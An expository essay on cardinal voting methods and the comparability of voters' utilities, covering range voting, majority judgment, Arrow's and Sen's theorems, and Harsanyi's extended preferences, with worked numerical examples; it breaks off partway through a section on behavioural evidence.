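# Comparing voters' utilities and the information that cardinal voting methods require

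## Preferences, utilities and what a ballot records

In cardinal voting methods, each voter gives every candidate a score or a grade. Under range voting, a voter might give one candidate 99 points, another 46 and a third none, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The more familiar ordinal methods use only the order in which voters rank the candidates. Supporters of cardinal methods object that a ranking leaves out how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to the next. Critics reply that adding up scores treats one voter's point as equal to another's, and they ask what could make the two equal. Some also doubt that a voter's preferences fit a numerical scale at all.

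The argument belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group reaches a joint decision from its members' preferences or interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who backed rival ways of counting rankings in eighteenth-century France. Economists later introduced the term "utility" to the field. Some writers use it for the order of a person's preferences, some for their strength, and some for how well that person's life is going.

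### From an order to a scale

A preference ordering is a list of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. It has to be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or likes them equally. It also has to be transitive, meaning that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that people without it can lose money for nothing. Someone who prefers A to C, B to A and C to B would pay a little to swap C for A, then swap A for B and B for C, and end up with C again and less money. Completeness is harder to defend, because a person may have no view about some pairs.

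If an ordering over finitely many options meets both conditions, we can assign numbers to the options so that a more preferred option always has a higher number. These numbers, called ordinal utilities, represent only the order, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 1000, 2, 1. Arithmetic on them is therefore unreliable, because which of two averages is higher can depend on the numbers chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But 5 is the highest of the four utilities, so raising it to 10 preserves the order while increasing the second pair's average to 5.

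Numbers that reflect strength of preference require richer evidence than a ranking. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found it in choices between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An experimenter offers a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery for a trip to Cardiff or Amsterdam, then varies the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, because the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

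The 0 and the 1 were free choices. Starting from 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, the same answer puts Bangkok at 4. The two scales stand in the relation u′ = 4u + 1, and in general the traveller's choices fix the utilities only up to

u′ = au + b, with a above zero.

Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, by a zero and a unit. Changing the zero and the unit doesn't change the ratio between gaps. On both scales, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. Utilities measured on this kind of scale are called cardinal.

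The construction works only for someone who values a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences can be represented this way if they meet two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that, when one option is ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle option. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Even when these conditions hold, people can disagree about what the 3/4 measures. A traveller who hates gambling will demand better odds before giving up Bangkok, so the number reflects that dislike as well as any feelings about Bangkok.

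The procedure does not link one person's scale to another's. Two travellers could give identical answers to every lottery, and so both be assigned utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory notes that one cannot even infer that the difference between Bangkok and Amsterdam matters equally to both travellers.

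### Measurement, comparison and the ballot

How precisely one person's utility can be measured is thus a separate question from whether it can be compared with someone else's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, divides the standard assumptions about utility into a part about measurement within a person and a part about comparison between persons. A theorist can consistently hold that preferences only rank options and still say that a patient in agony is worse off than the doctor. Someone who thinks the differences between each person's utilities have exact ratios can also, without contradiction, refuse to make any comparison between people.

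A ballot records the marks a voter chose to make under a set of instructions, not the voter's utilities or how they compare with another voter's. Warren D. Smith, in *range voting*, gives 46, 0, 32 and 99 as a possible vote among four candidates, and advises voters to give their best candidate 99 and their worst 0. If they follow this advice, a voter who thinks the worst candidate would be a catastrophe and a voter who barely cares who wins will both write a 99 and a 0. The ballot also doesn't show exactly what a single voter prefers. Someone whose utilities for three candidates are 0, 3/4 and 1 might write 0, 74 and 99, or might write 0, 99 and 99 to help the middle candidate beat the worst.

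Information about utility can fail to reach an election because comparisons of utility are meaningless, or because they are meaningful but unavailable, a distinction Roberts (2006) draws in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. No ballot could supply meaningless comparisons, but better questions might elicit those that are merely unavailable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice says that using rankings alone may be reasonable in elections because officials often cannot get anything more out of voters, whereas a planner assessing people's welfare may have grounds for using more.

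### Four assumptions about what the numbers mean

In 1970, while extending Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, Amartya Sen found an exact way to state an assumption about how much information utilities contain. The statement is a list of every change one could make to the whole population's utilities without altering any fact. A rule for ranking options respects the assumption if none of these changes affects its ranking. Four such lists matter most for voting.

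| Assumption | Changes that lose no information | Comparisons that keep their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | Any order-preserving change to each person's numbers, with a different change for each person if one likes | Which of two options a given person prefers |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | Each person's u becomes au + b, where a and b may differ from person to person | The order of one person's options and the ratios between that person's gaps |
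| Unit comparable | Each person's u becomes au + b, with the same a for everyone and a separate b for each | One person's gain or loss against another's, as well as everything within a person |
| Level comparable | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Who is better off, though not by how much |

The more changes an assumption permits, the less information the utility numbers carry and the fewer rules can respect it. Baccelli's definitions imply that if a rule's result stays the same under all the ordinal, non-comparable changes, it also stays the same under the changes on the other three lists. Neither of the lists for unit and level comparability contains the other, as a small example shows.

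Suppose policy x gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 5, while policy y gives Ann 2 and Ben 3. A utilitarian adds the utilities and prefers x by 6 to 5. Maximin, the rule that considers only whoever is worst off, favours y, because the lowest number is 2 under y and 1 under x. Unit comparability permits adding 3 to both of Ann's numbers. The sums become 9 and 8, so the utilitarian still prefers x, but the lowest numbers are now 4 under x and 3 under y, so maximin favours x too. Level comparability permits lowering Ben's original 5 to 3.5, because the order of all four numbers stays the same. Maximin still favours y, but the utilitarian now prefers y as well, by 5 to 4.5. Adding utilities therefore requires a common unit but not common levels, and maximin requires the reverse. Making both kinds of comparison requires a stronger assumption, that the information is preserved only when the same a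 and the same b apply to everyone.

### Six voting methods

An example with 100 voters, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, is enough to distinguish the main methods. Thirty-four voters rank X first, then Y, then Z; 33 rank them Y, Z, X; and 33 rank them Z, Y, X.

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. X wins with 34 votes, although the other 66 voters all rank X last. Pairwise majority compares the candidates two at a time, and the one preferred by more voters wins each comparison. Y beats X by 66 to 34 and beats Z by 67 to 33. Pairwise majority does not always produce a winner. Condorcet noticed that when three voters have the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and another prefers Z to X.

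With m candidates, the Borda count gives a voter's first choice m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Here Y gets 133 points, Z 99 and X 68.

Approval voting lets each voter approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The rankings no longer settle the result, because it also depends on how many candidates each voter approves. If everyone approves only a first choice, X wins with 34 approvals, and if everyone approves two candidates, Y wins with 100.

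Range voting lets voters give more information. Each voter scores every candidate between fixed limits, such as 0 and 99, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Smith states the rule in terms of the highest average, which produces the same winner if every voter scores every candidate. He also describes a variant in which voters may leave candidates unscored, and there totals and averages can produce different winners. Approval voting is range voting with only two scores, 0 and 1.

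Balinski and Laraki (2007) proposed majority judgment in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*. Voters grade each candidate with words or letters instead of numbers. The essay *Majority judgment* suggests grades from Great down to Terrible. The candidate with the highest median grade wins, and a further rule breaks ties. If five voters give a candidate A, B, B, E and E, the median is B. If one voter then changes an E to a C, the median stays at B, but the average, scored from 4 for an A to 0 for an E, rises from 2 to 2.4. The median depends on the order of the grades and not on the distance between them, but it still relies on an A meaning the same thing from every voter.

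The word "cardinal" has two meanings here. In "cardinal utility" it describes numbers for which ratios of differences are meaningful. In "cardinal method" it describes a ballot with a score or grade for each candidate. The form of a method's ballot is therefore not enough to determine what the method assumes about utility. For example, majority judgment is a cardinal method, but its grades carry only an order, while the Borda count is an ordinal method that adds up numbers.

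### A change of unit that changes the winner

In an election with three voters and two candidates, voter 1 has utility 10 for A and 0 for B, and voters 2 and 3 each have 0 for A and 4 for B. A rule that picks the utilitarian winner, the candidate with the largest sum of voters' utilities, elects A by 10 to 8.

Halving voter 1's utilities makes A worth 5 and leaves B at 0. Voter 1 still prefers A and would accept and refuse the same lotteries as before. But B now leads by 8 to 5, so the winner has changed even though no voter's preferences have.

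The problem comes entirely from the unit chosen for each voter. Changing a voter's zero point doesn't affect the margin. If we add 100 to both of voter 2's numbers, A leads by 110 to 108, which is still a margin of 2. Halving all three voters' numbers also leaves A ahead, by 5 to 4. But if we multiply only voter 1's numbers by a factor k, A wins only if 10k is greater than 8, so k must be above 0.8. The utilitarian should therefore elect A only if the result matters more than twice as much to voter 1 as it does to each of the others. Asking the three voters separately about lotteries cannot establish whether it does.

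The problem does not arise for plurality, pairwise majority or the Borda count, because they do not use the size of the gaps. All three elect B by two voters to one. A utilitarian can defend that result if the three voters have equal stakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises total utility weights voters in proportion to their stakes. Here the weights would be 10, 4 and 4, which would elect A, but the official who set them would first have to know that all three numbers are in the same unit.

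Range voting can elect either candidate, depending on how voters fill in their ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, A wins by 10 to 8 if voters copy out the utilities above, but B wins by 20 to 10 if they take Smith's advice and use the full range. The scale gives all voters the same scores to choose from, but it remains open whether a point represents the same amount of utility for each of them.

This leaves open whether anything can make a gain to voter 1 comparable with a gain to voter 2, whether a fact about their minds, a moral judgement or a convention set by the ballot's designer. If nothing can, we must also ask whether an election needs such comparisons.

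With more than two candidates, there is also a question of whether each voter's own preferences are precise enough to define a utility scale. Suppose a third candidate, C, enters the race and voter 1 scores C at 7. On the lottery construction, this means that voter 1 would be indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 7/10 chance of A and a 3/10 chance of B. Voter 1 may never have had a preference that exact, and may not even be able to say whether C is better than A, worse, or equally good. In that case, voter 1 had no utility scale that could be halved.

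## The case that voters' utilities cannot be compared

Doubts about adding up different people's happiness are as old as utilitarianism. Its founder, Jeremy Bentham, wrote that one "might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears", a remark that opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore 2009). The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002), gave a reason for the doubt. For all we know, Jevons wrote, one mind may be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it is more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, nobody will ever find out, because both people would make the same choices.

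### Robbins, Arrow and Myerson

The economist Lionel Robbins used this doubt to limit what economists could present as science. Robbins (1932) criticized an argument for moving income from rich to poor. According to that argument, a person values an additional pound less as their income rises, so a rich person values a pound less than a poor person does, and transferring it raises total utility. Robbins objected to using how one person's valuation changes with income to compare the valuations of two different people.

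Robbins asked how anyone would settle a disagreement. If two observers dispute whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer both goods and watch. Suppose instead that they dispute whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim to get more, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that examining their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

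He then imagined someone from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of an inferior caste. We could call the claim hateful, but we could not refute it or prove our own assumption that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. Robbins was willing to keep that assumption because he thought it convenient and believed that modern societies run on any other would be unstable. He objected only to calling it a scientific finding. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

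The same difficulty arises in elections. Supporters of each candidate may insist that defeat would hurt them more, and on Robbins's view no observation could show who was right. He could still defend equal votes as a political principle, but he could not accept that adding up voters' scores shows which candidate would satisfy the electorate most.

Kenneth Arrow went further in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He assumed that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and concluded that an ordering describes a person's tastes completely. In his 1951 book, as List quotes it, he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He added that measuring a single person's utility has no meaning relevant to welfare either. On this view, even a perfect lottery scale for every voter would add nothing useful to their rankings.

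*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) reports a narrower point that the game theorist Roger Myerson made in 1985. Nobody can choose between being one person in one state of the world and a different person in another. An experimenter can offer Ann a choice between a ticket to Bangkok and a lottery, but not between being herself under one president and being Ben under another. Her choices can therefore reveal how she compares outcomes for herself, but not how her gains compare with Ben's. Ballots have the same limit, because voters choose only among candidates.

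### Meaningless, unknowable or a value judgement

These arguments support different conclusions. The claim that an election matters more than twice as much to one voter as to another might be meaningless or, in line with Roberts's distinction, meaningful but impossible to check. It might also be a value judgement, a decision to give the first voter's gains more weight. Arrow wrote in 1951 that such claims are meaningless. Myerson's point is about what we can learn from choices. Robbins held both that observation could never verify a comparison and that anyone who makes one is adopting a norm.

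List's definitions help separate the first two possibilities. A theory is underdetermined by a set of observations if it is consistent with them but they don't imply it, so a rival theory could also fit. It is indeterminate if, in addition, there is no fact about which rival is correct. List supposes that we know every choice people would make between lotteries, along with their facial expressions, heartbeats and neural activity. Even with this evidence, which is far more than we will ever have, the comparisons are still underdetermined. If Ann's pulse rises twice as much as Ben's, we can infer that she gains twice as much utility only by assuming that an extra heartbeat represents the same amount of utility in both of them, which the readings do not establish.

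Arrow's conclusion requires a further assumption, that a question has no factual answer if no evidence could settle it. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces this assumption to logical positivism, a 1920s philosophical movement that held that only statements we can verify by observation are meaningful. In 1947 the economist Paul Samuelson applied a similar test to economics, writing that every assumption either restricts the empirical data or is meaningless. Pearce complains that economists went from calling information "meaningless" in this technical sense to treating it as if nobody should care about it.

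Pearce's counterexample has five kindergarten children and two options, x and y. Four of the children prefer x and one prefers y, so Pearce would choose x if he knew only their rankings. A messenger then explains that x gives each of the four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has an illness that will kill her under x but that doctors will treat under y. Pearce switches to y, although no child's ranking has changed. He expects the objection that the messenger described the options rather than the preferences, so he changes the story. Now the four children hardly care and want to go back to playing, while the fifth says that x would plunge her into a crisis from which she might never recover. Pearce again leans towards y.

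The example makes it hard to believe that comparisons are meaningless, or that rankings contain everything relevant to a good decision. It is a much weaker objection to the other two forms of scepticism. Pearce calls his conclusions guesses, and Robbins could reply that Pearce is making a moral judgement about the children. Arrow's position also softened. According to Lehtinen, Arrow was treating comparisons of intensity as a problem of knowledge by 1977, and in 1978 he acknowledged that comparisons of order between people might be possible.

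If comparisons of voters' utilities are meaningful but unknowable, the totals in a range-voting election might measure welfare correctly, but nobody could tell when they did. If the comparisons are value judgements, an electorate could openly adopt a rule for weighing its members' gains, but it could not defend the rule as a factual finding about them.

### From comparisons to a preference for rankings

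Some voting theorists use these doubts to argue for ordinal methods. When the economist Jean-François Laslier polled specialists at a meeting on voting theory, Dan Felsenthal defended the principle that the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other by a majority, should win. In the comment that Lehtinen quotes, Felsenthal objected that taking strength of preference into account, as range voting does, can deny victory to the Condorcet winner or even elect the Condorcet loser, who loses to every other candidate. He wrote that doing so also implies that interpersonal comparisons of utility are "possible and acceptable", and he flatly denied that they are.

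The earlier election that A won by 10 points to 8 illustrates both complaints. Two of the three voters preferred B, so range voting elected the Condorcet loser. The only defence of that result is that voter 1's 10 points represent a larger gain than the other two voters' 8 points combined, and Felsenthal argues that nobody is entitled to make that comparison.

The philosopher Mathias Risse makes a more moderate argument, also in a passage quoted by Lehtinen. Risse grants that we would often like to use the strength of people's preferences, but argues that the choice of a voting rule also depends on what information "one can reliably elicit". More fine-grained information is more problematic to compare across people, and voters can manipulate it. Risse's argument therefore holds even if comparisons are meaningful. A reliable way to elicit them would weaken his argument, but not Felsenthal's.

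Both arguments assume that adding points amounts to comparing utilities and that counting rankings does not. Lehtinen rejects this assumption, arguing that comparisons concern voters' utilities, not the rule that counts their ballots. Someone who accepts the assumption might still hope to avoid the difficulty by putting every voter on the same scale before adding the points.

### Arrow's three-voter example

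Arrow gave an example against a rule that sets each voter's best candidate at 1 and worst at 0, places the others in between, and elects the candidate with the highest total. Relative utilitarianism is based on this procedure. In the example, which Lehtinen sets out in full, two voters rate A just above B, a third rates B well above A, and all three put C last.

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
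|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with C in the race | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B, with C in the race | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, after C has gone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, after C has gone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B wins while C is in the race. Without C, the rule gives each voter's preferred candidate 1 and the other 0, and A wins. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, but the unit on each voter's scale has changed. The gap between A and B has grown tenfold for voters 1 and 2, from 0.1 to 1, but has only doubled for voter 3, from 0.5 to 1. Voter 3's gap counted five times as much as voter 1's when C was in the race, and now the two count equally. The rate at which the rule trades one voter's gains against another's therefore depended on C, even though every voter puts C last.

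Arrow concluded that the rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the social ranking of two options depend only on what individuals think of those two. (This is different from the independence condition on lotteries.) In his 1950 paper, he defended the requirement by imagining that a candidate dies after voters have cast their ballots. He argued that officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and work from what remains, because otherwise the result could depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day.

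Strictly speaking, removing C does not test the requirement. As Lehtinen notes, Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman pointed out in 1991 that the requirement applies when preferences change but the set of options stays the same. Arrow also gave a version of the example that meets this objection. C stays in the race, but voters 1 and 2 now like C as much as A, and voter 3 likes C as much as B. The totals become 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. A has moved above B, although each voter still ranks those two as before.

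The example is less damaging to range voting if voters do not rescale. If officials cross out C and recount the original scores, B still wins by 2.8 to 2.5. The result changes only if the rule stretches the remaining scores to the full range, or if voters do so themselves, as Smith advises. The objection also applies to some ordinal methods. In another of Arrow's examples, two voters rank four candidates x, y, z, w and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for the four places, x beats z by 10 to 8. Without y, and with 3, 2 and 1 points for the remaining places, x and z tie at 7. This scoring is the Borda count with one extra point for every place, so the Borda count fails Arrow's requirement too.

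Lehtinen replies that Arrow's example confuses what voters feel with what they can express. Suppose the numbers in the first three rows represent how much each voter would enjoy or suffer under each candidate. Then voters 1 and 2 still have utility 0.9 for B after C has gone, and voter 3 still has 0.5 for A. B remains the utilitarian winner by 2.8 to 2.5. The only change is that voters can no longer report the size of the gap between A and B, because the rule now makes everyone give one candidate a 1 and the other a 0. A utilitarian would say that the rule elects A when B ought to win. If the voters' feelings had changed to match the last two rows, a utilitarian would accept A's victory.

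Lehtinen accepts that the example proves the rule violates Arrow's requirement when we use it to make decisions. He also accepts that someone who treats utility as a mere representation of choices can consistently let B's number fall from 0.9 to 0. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "utility" refers to. If it refers to feelings or the satisfaction of desires, C's departure cannot change the facts about A and B.

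But Lehtinen assumes in his reply that the original numbers were in a common unit. Without one, nobody could say that B was the utilitarian winner. Nothing in the example shows that voter 3's half point is worth more than the two tenths of a point on the other side. Lehtinen agrees that reliable information about such comparisons is unobtainable. He uses the comparisons to test voting rules on invented electorates, where the theorist stipulates the utilities.

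### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Arrow's best-known result concerns every possible rule, not just the one in his example. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. We want a rule that takes everyone's utilities and returns a social ranking, complete and transitive like an individual's. In the version that Baccelli states, the rule must meet these conditions:

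- It works for every possible combination of utilities.
- If everyone has a higher utility for x than for y, it ranks x above y.
- If everyone's utilities for x and y stay the same, so does its ranking of x and y, whatever happens to the utilities of other options.
- No single voter is a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the social ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions if utilities are ordinal and non-comparable. Sen proved in 1970 that this remains true if utilities are cardinal and non-comparable. Using lotteries to measure each voter's utilities on a precise scale therefore does not avoid this result if the scales cannot be compared between voters.

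The information that a cardinal scale adds to an ordering consists of ratios between gaps in utility, and a ratio needs two gaps. With only A and B, each voter has one gap. A third option would show whether that gap is large or small by the voter's standards, but the independence condition forbids the rule from using one.

The argument can be made exact. Let u be a voter's utilities in one situation and v the same voter's utilities in another, and suppose that the voter prefers x to y in both. The gaps between x and y may be very different. Because the scale's zero and unit are free choices, we can replace u with w = au + b, where

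a = (v(x) − v(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)) and b = v(x) − a·u(x).

The number a is above zero because both gaps have the same sign. The new utilities w match v on x and y. In Arrow's example, voter 1 has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for A, B and C. Suppose the same voter has utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 in a second situation, so that A is far ahead of B. Then a = 0.9/0.1 = 9 and b = 1 − 9 = −8. The rescaled utilities are 1 for A, 0.1 for B and −8 for C. They match the utilities in the second situation for A and B, and differ only for C.

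Non-comparability lets us do this separately for every voter, with a different a and b each time. (A voter who is indifferent between x and y in both situations needs only a shift of the zero point.) Moving from u to w changes no information, so the social ranking must stay the same. Moving from w to v changes no one's utilities for x and y, so independence requires the social ranking of x and y to stay the same. So u and v give the same social ranking of x and y. Since we assumed only that each voter orders x and y the same way in u and v, the rule can use only those orderings to rank the two options, and Arrow's original theorem applies.

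The case of two voters shows how orderings then lead to a dictator. Suppose society prefers x to y whenever voter 1 prefers x and voter 2 prefers y. Let voter 1 rank the options x, y, z and voter 2 rank them y, z, x. Society prefers x to y by assumption, and y to z because both voters do. By transitivity it prefers x to z, as voter 1 does, although voter 2 prefers z. By independence, it must then prefer x to z whenever the two voters disagree in this way. Arrow repeated the step with other rankings to show that voter 1 prevails on every pair.

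Society might try to avoid this by treating x and y as equally good whenever the voters disagree about them. With the same two rankings, x would then be equal to y, and y better than z, so x would again be better than z. Voter 1 would prevail on that pair, and the same steps would extend voter 1's power to every other pair, including x and y, which contradicts the tie we assumed.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, reach the same conclusion by examining a list of familiar rules, including utilitarianism and maximin. Of the rules they list, only those that follow a single named person's utility give results that stay the same under every change that ordinal, non-comparable utility permits.

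Non-comparability is one of the theorem's assumptions, so none of this proves that comparisons are impossible. A reader who finds the other conditions compelling could take the theorem as a reason to make comparisons. Baccelli records that several theorists in the 1970s thought they had to choose between comparisons and dictatorship, while most now regard giving up independence as another option. Felsenthal's preferred principle, pairwise majority, satisfies independence and needs no numbers, but it sometimes fails to produce a ranking because of Condorcet's cycles.

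### A change of scale or a change in well-being

The step from u to w to v relies on treating matching sets of numbers as the same information. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that this confuses a change in the scale with a change in people's lives. If everyone's utilities double, everyone may be better off, or we may have started measuring in units half the size. Sen had noticed in 1977 that his framework could not distinguish the two cases, but he did not propose a remedy.

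Morreau and Weymark illustrate the problem with two people and a rule that maximises total well-being unless someone falls below a fixed threshold, when it gives priority to the worse off. If the threshold is 30, and option x gives the two people 40 and 70 while option y gives both 50, everyone is above the threshold. The rule therefore selects x, whose total is 110 rather than 100. A disaster then halves everyone's well-being. On the same scale, x now gives 20 and 35, and y gives 25 to each. Both options now leave someone below the threshold, so the rule selects y, which is better for the worse-off person.

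If we now halve the unit of measurement, the numbers return to 40 and 70 for x and 50 each for y, although nobody's life has improved. A change of unit shouldn't affect the decision, so the rule should still rank y above x. But the numbers are the same as at the start, so independence requires the rule to rank x above y. The framework rules out a reasonable response to a real disaster because it cannot represent the fact that the disaster has happened.

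Their solution is to give the rule the scales along with the numbers, as one would state a length in metres or feet. Independence then applies only between situations measured on the same scales, and the requirement to ignore rescaling applies only when only the scales have changed. Together, the two requirements no longer reduce cardinal utilities to orderings. In the example above, voter 1's rescaled utilities of 1 and 0.1 represent a slight preference for A in new units, while the same numbers in the second situation represent a much stronger preference in the old units, so independence no longer forces the rule to treat the two situations alike.

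The objection weakens the case for concluding from Sen's theorem that cardinal information is useless, but it doesn't answer Robbins's question. Using the scales in an election requires knowing what a unit on voter 1's scale means and how it relates to a unit on voter 2's. This problem doesn't arise in Morreau and Weymark's example, which starts with both people measured on a common scale.

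## The case that voters' utilities can be compared

People compare strangers' gains and losses all the time. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Donald, who sends $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets. Donald loses very little, a child in a malarial region stands to gain far more, and he gives the money because he believes this. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some such comparisons are true, so they reject any theory of well-being that denies them all. It is harder to explain what makes these comparisons true and how anyone could know that they are.

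### Preferences about being someone else

Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. These two rankings alone contain no link between them. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed one. Makena may also prefer eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call such attitudes extended preferences. Ranking Makena's position against Laurence's already compares their utility levels. If someone also ranks lotteries over these positions, the method that put Bangkok at 3/4 gives a single utility scale for both people, with a common unit.

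Myerson pointed out that nobody can choose to be someone else. Greaves and Lederman reply that people can prefer things they cannot choose, as a sick person prefers to be well when there is no cure. Makena can also have a preference about being Laurence without making sense of an impossible world in which Makena is Laurence. Greaves and Lederman compare her to Heimson, a madman in an example by the philosopher David Lewis. Heimson believes that he is David Hume, though he may know that Heimson is not Hume. His delusion is about which person he himself is, and if beliefs can be about that, so can preferences.

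Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who ranks policies as if equally likely to be anyone in society. As Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes the model, the observer empathises with each person so fully as to take over that person's preferences. Let V(x, i) be the observer's utility for being person i under policy x. With n people, the observer's expected utility from x is the average

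(V(x, 1) + V(x, 2) + … + V(x, n)) / n.

In the earlier three-voter election, A had 10 units of utility in total and B had 8. An observer who used the voters' own numbers would get 10/3 from A and 8/3 from B, and would choose A.

But the observer can't learn how voter 1's gain compares with voter 2's just by adopting voter 1's preferences. If the observer ranks lotteries over each voter's prospects as that voter does, then V(x, i) = aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ, where uᵢ is any scale that fits voter i's choices. The multipliers aᵢ, which Harsanyi called "conversion ratios", bring everyone's utilities to a common unit. They have to come from the observer's own preferences between being one voter and being another.

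### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem that does not need the imagined lottery over identities. It assumes that every individual's ranking of lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

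W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

The assumption about indifference makes social utility depend only on individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, p and q, each individual's utility for the coin toss is the average of their utilities for p and q, and society's utility is the average of its utilities for p and q. At other odds, the averages are weighted by the probabilities. The function that turns individual utilities into social utility must therefore preserve these averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does so. If society also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

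The theorem does not determine the weights. In the three-voter election, society prefers A if 10w₁ is greater than 4w₂ + 4w₃, so equal weights elect A. But if we halve voter 1's numbers, as before, we have to double voter 1's weight to keep the same ranking. Each weight therefore reflects both a choice of unit and a judgement about how much a person's gains matter, and we cannot use choices between lotteries to separate the two. Sen and the economist John Weymark have also questioned whether utilities derived from lotteries measure well-being. If they don't, Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare.

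### Disagreement about whose life is better

Extended preferences could supply the weights, but people's extended preferences may differ. Harsanyi thought that everyone's were fundamentally the same. He argued that people's genes and upbringing cause their tastes, so if one person prefers a life of adventure and another a quiet life, our description of the two lives has left out those causes. Once we include them, both people will rank the lives in the same order.

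Greaves and Lederman reject this argument with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement more than high earnings, and Neil values high earnings more. Even if we describe a banker's life in full, including the upbringing that makes a person love banking, Olga will still prefer an academic's life with an academic's tastes. Her own upbringing shaped the values she uses to compare the two lives, and adding detail to the lives does not change those values.

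Olga may also think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had to have them, she would rather they were frustrated. She would then prefer being an academic with those tastes to being a banker with them. By her ranking, Neil would be better off in a career he does not want. Yet Harsanyi's followers wanted extended preferences to support the theory that a person's life goes better the more it satisfies that person's own preferences.

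Such rankings can even be circular. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer policy w to policy z for themselves. Everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Olga under z than Neil under w, and would rather be Neil under z than Olga under w. If we respect all these preferences, Olga under w is better off than Olga under z, who is better off than Neil under w, who is better off than Neil under z, who is better off than Olga under w.

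A defender could rule out such cases by requiring that informed and rational people never rank a worse position above a better one. But then, if two such people rank a pair of positions in opposite ways, neither position can be better than the other. Greaves and Lederman point out that if even one person rationally regards education as bad, we can't say that a life with more of it is better than an otherwise similar life with less. The defender could go further and require everyone's extended preferences to match exactly the facts about who is better off. This guarantees agreement, but the theory can then no longer use preferences to explain who is better off, as it was supposed to do. Greaves and Lederman conclude that supporters of the preference theory should stop basing comparisons on extended preferences.

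The conclusion applies only to that theory of well-being. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasant experiences could compare people by the similarity of their brain states. An official could still use Harsanyi's exercise to make their own comparisons explicit, although an official like Olga would arrive at different weights from one like Neil.

### Evidence from behaviour and circumstances

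People rarely imagine being someone else when they make everyday comparisons of utility. List describes a cook choosing between Marmite pâté and chocolate crêpes for two guests, one who finds Marmite revolting and one who is a British connoisseur of it. The cook relies on the guests' faces, voices and remarks, and assumes that similar people in similar situations feel much the same.

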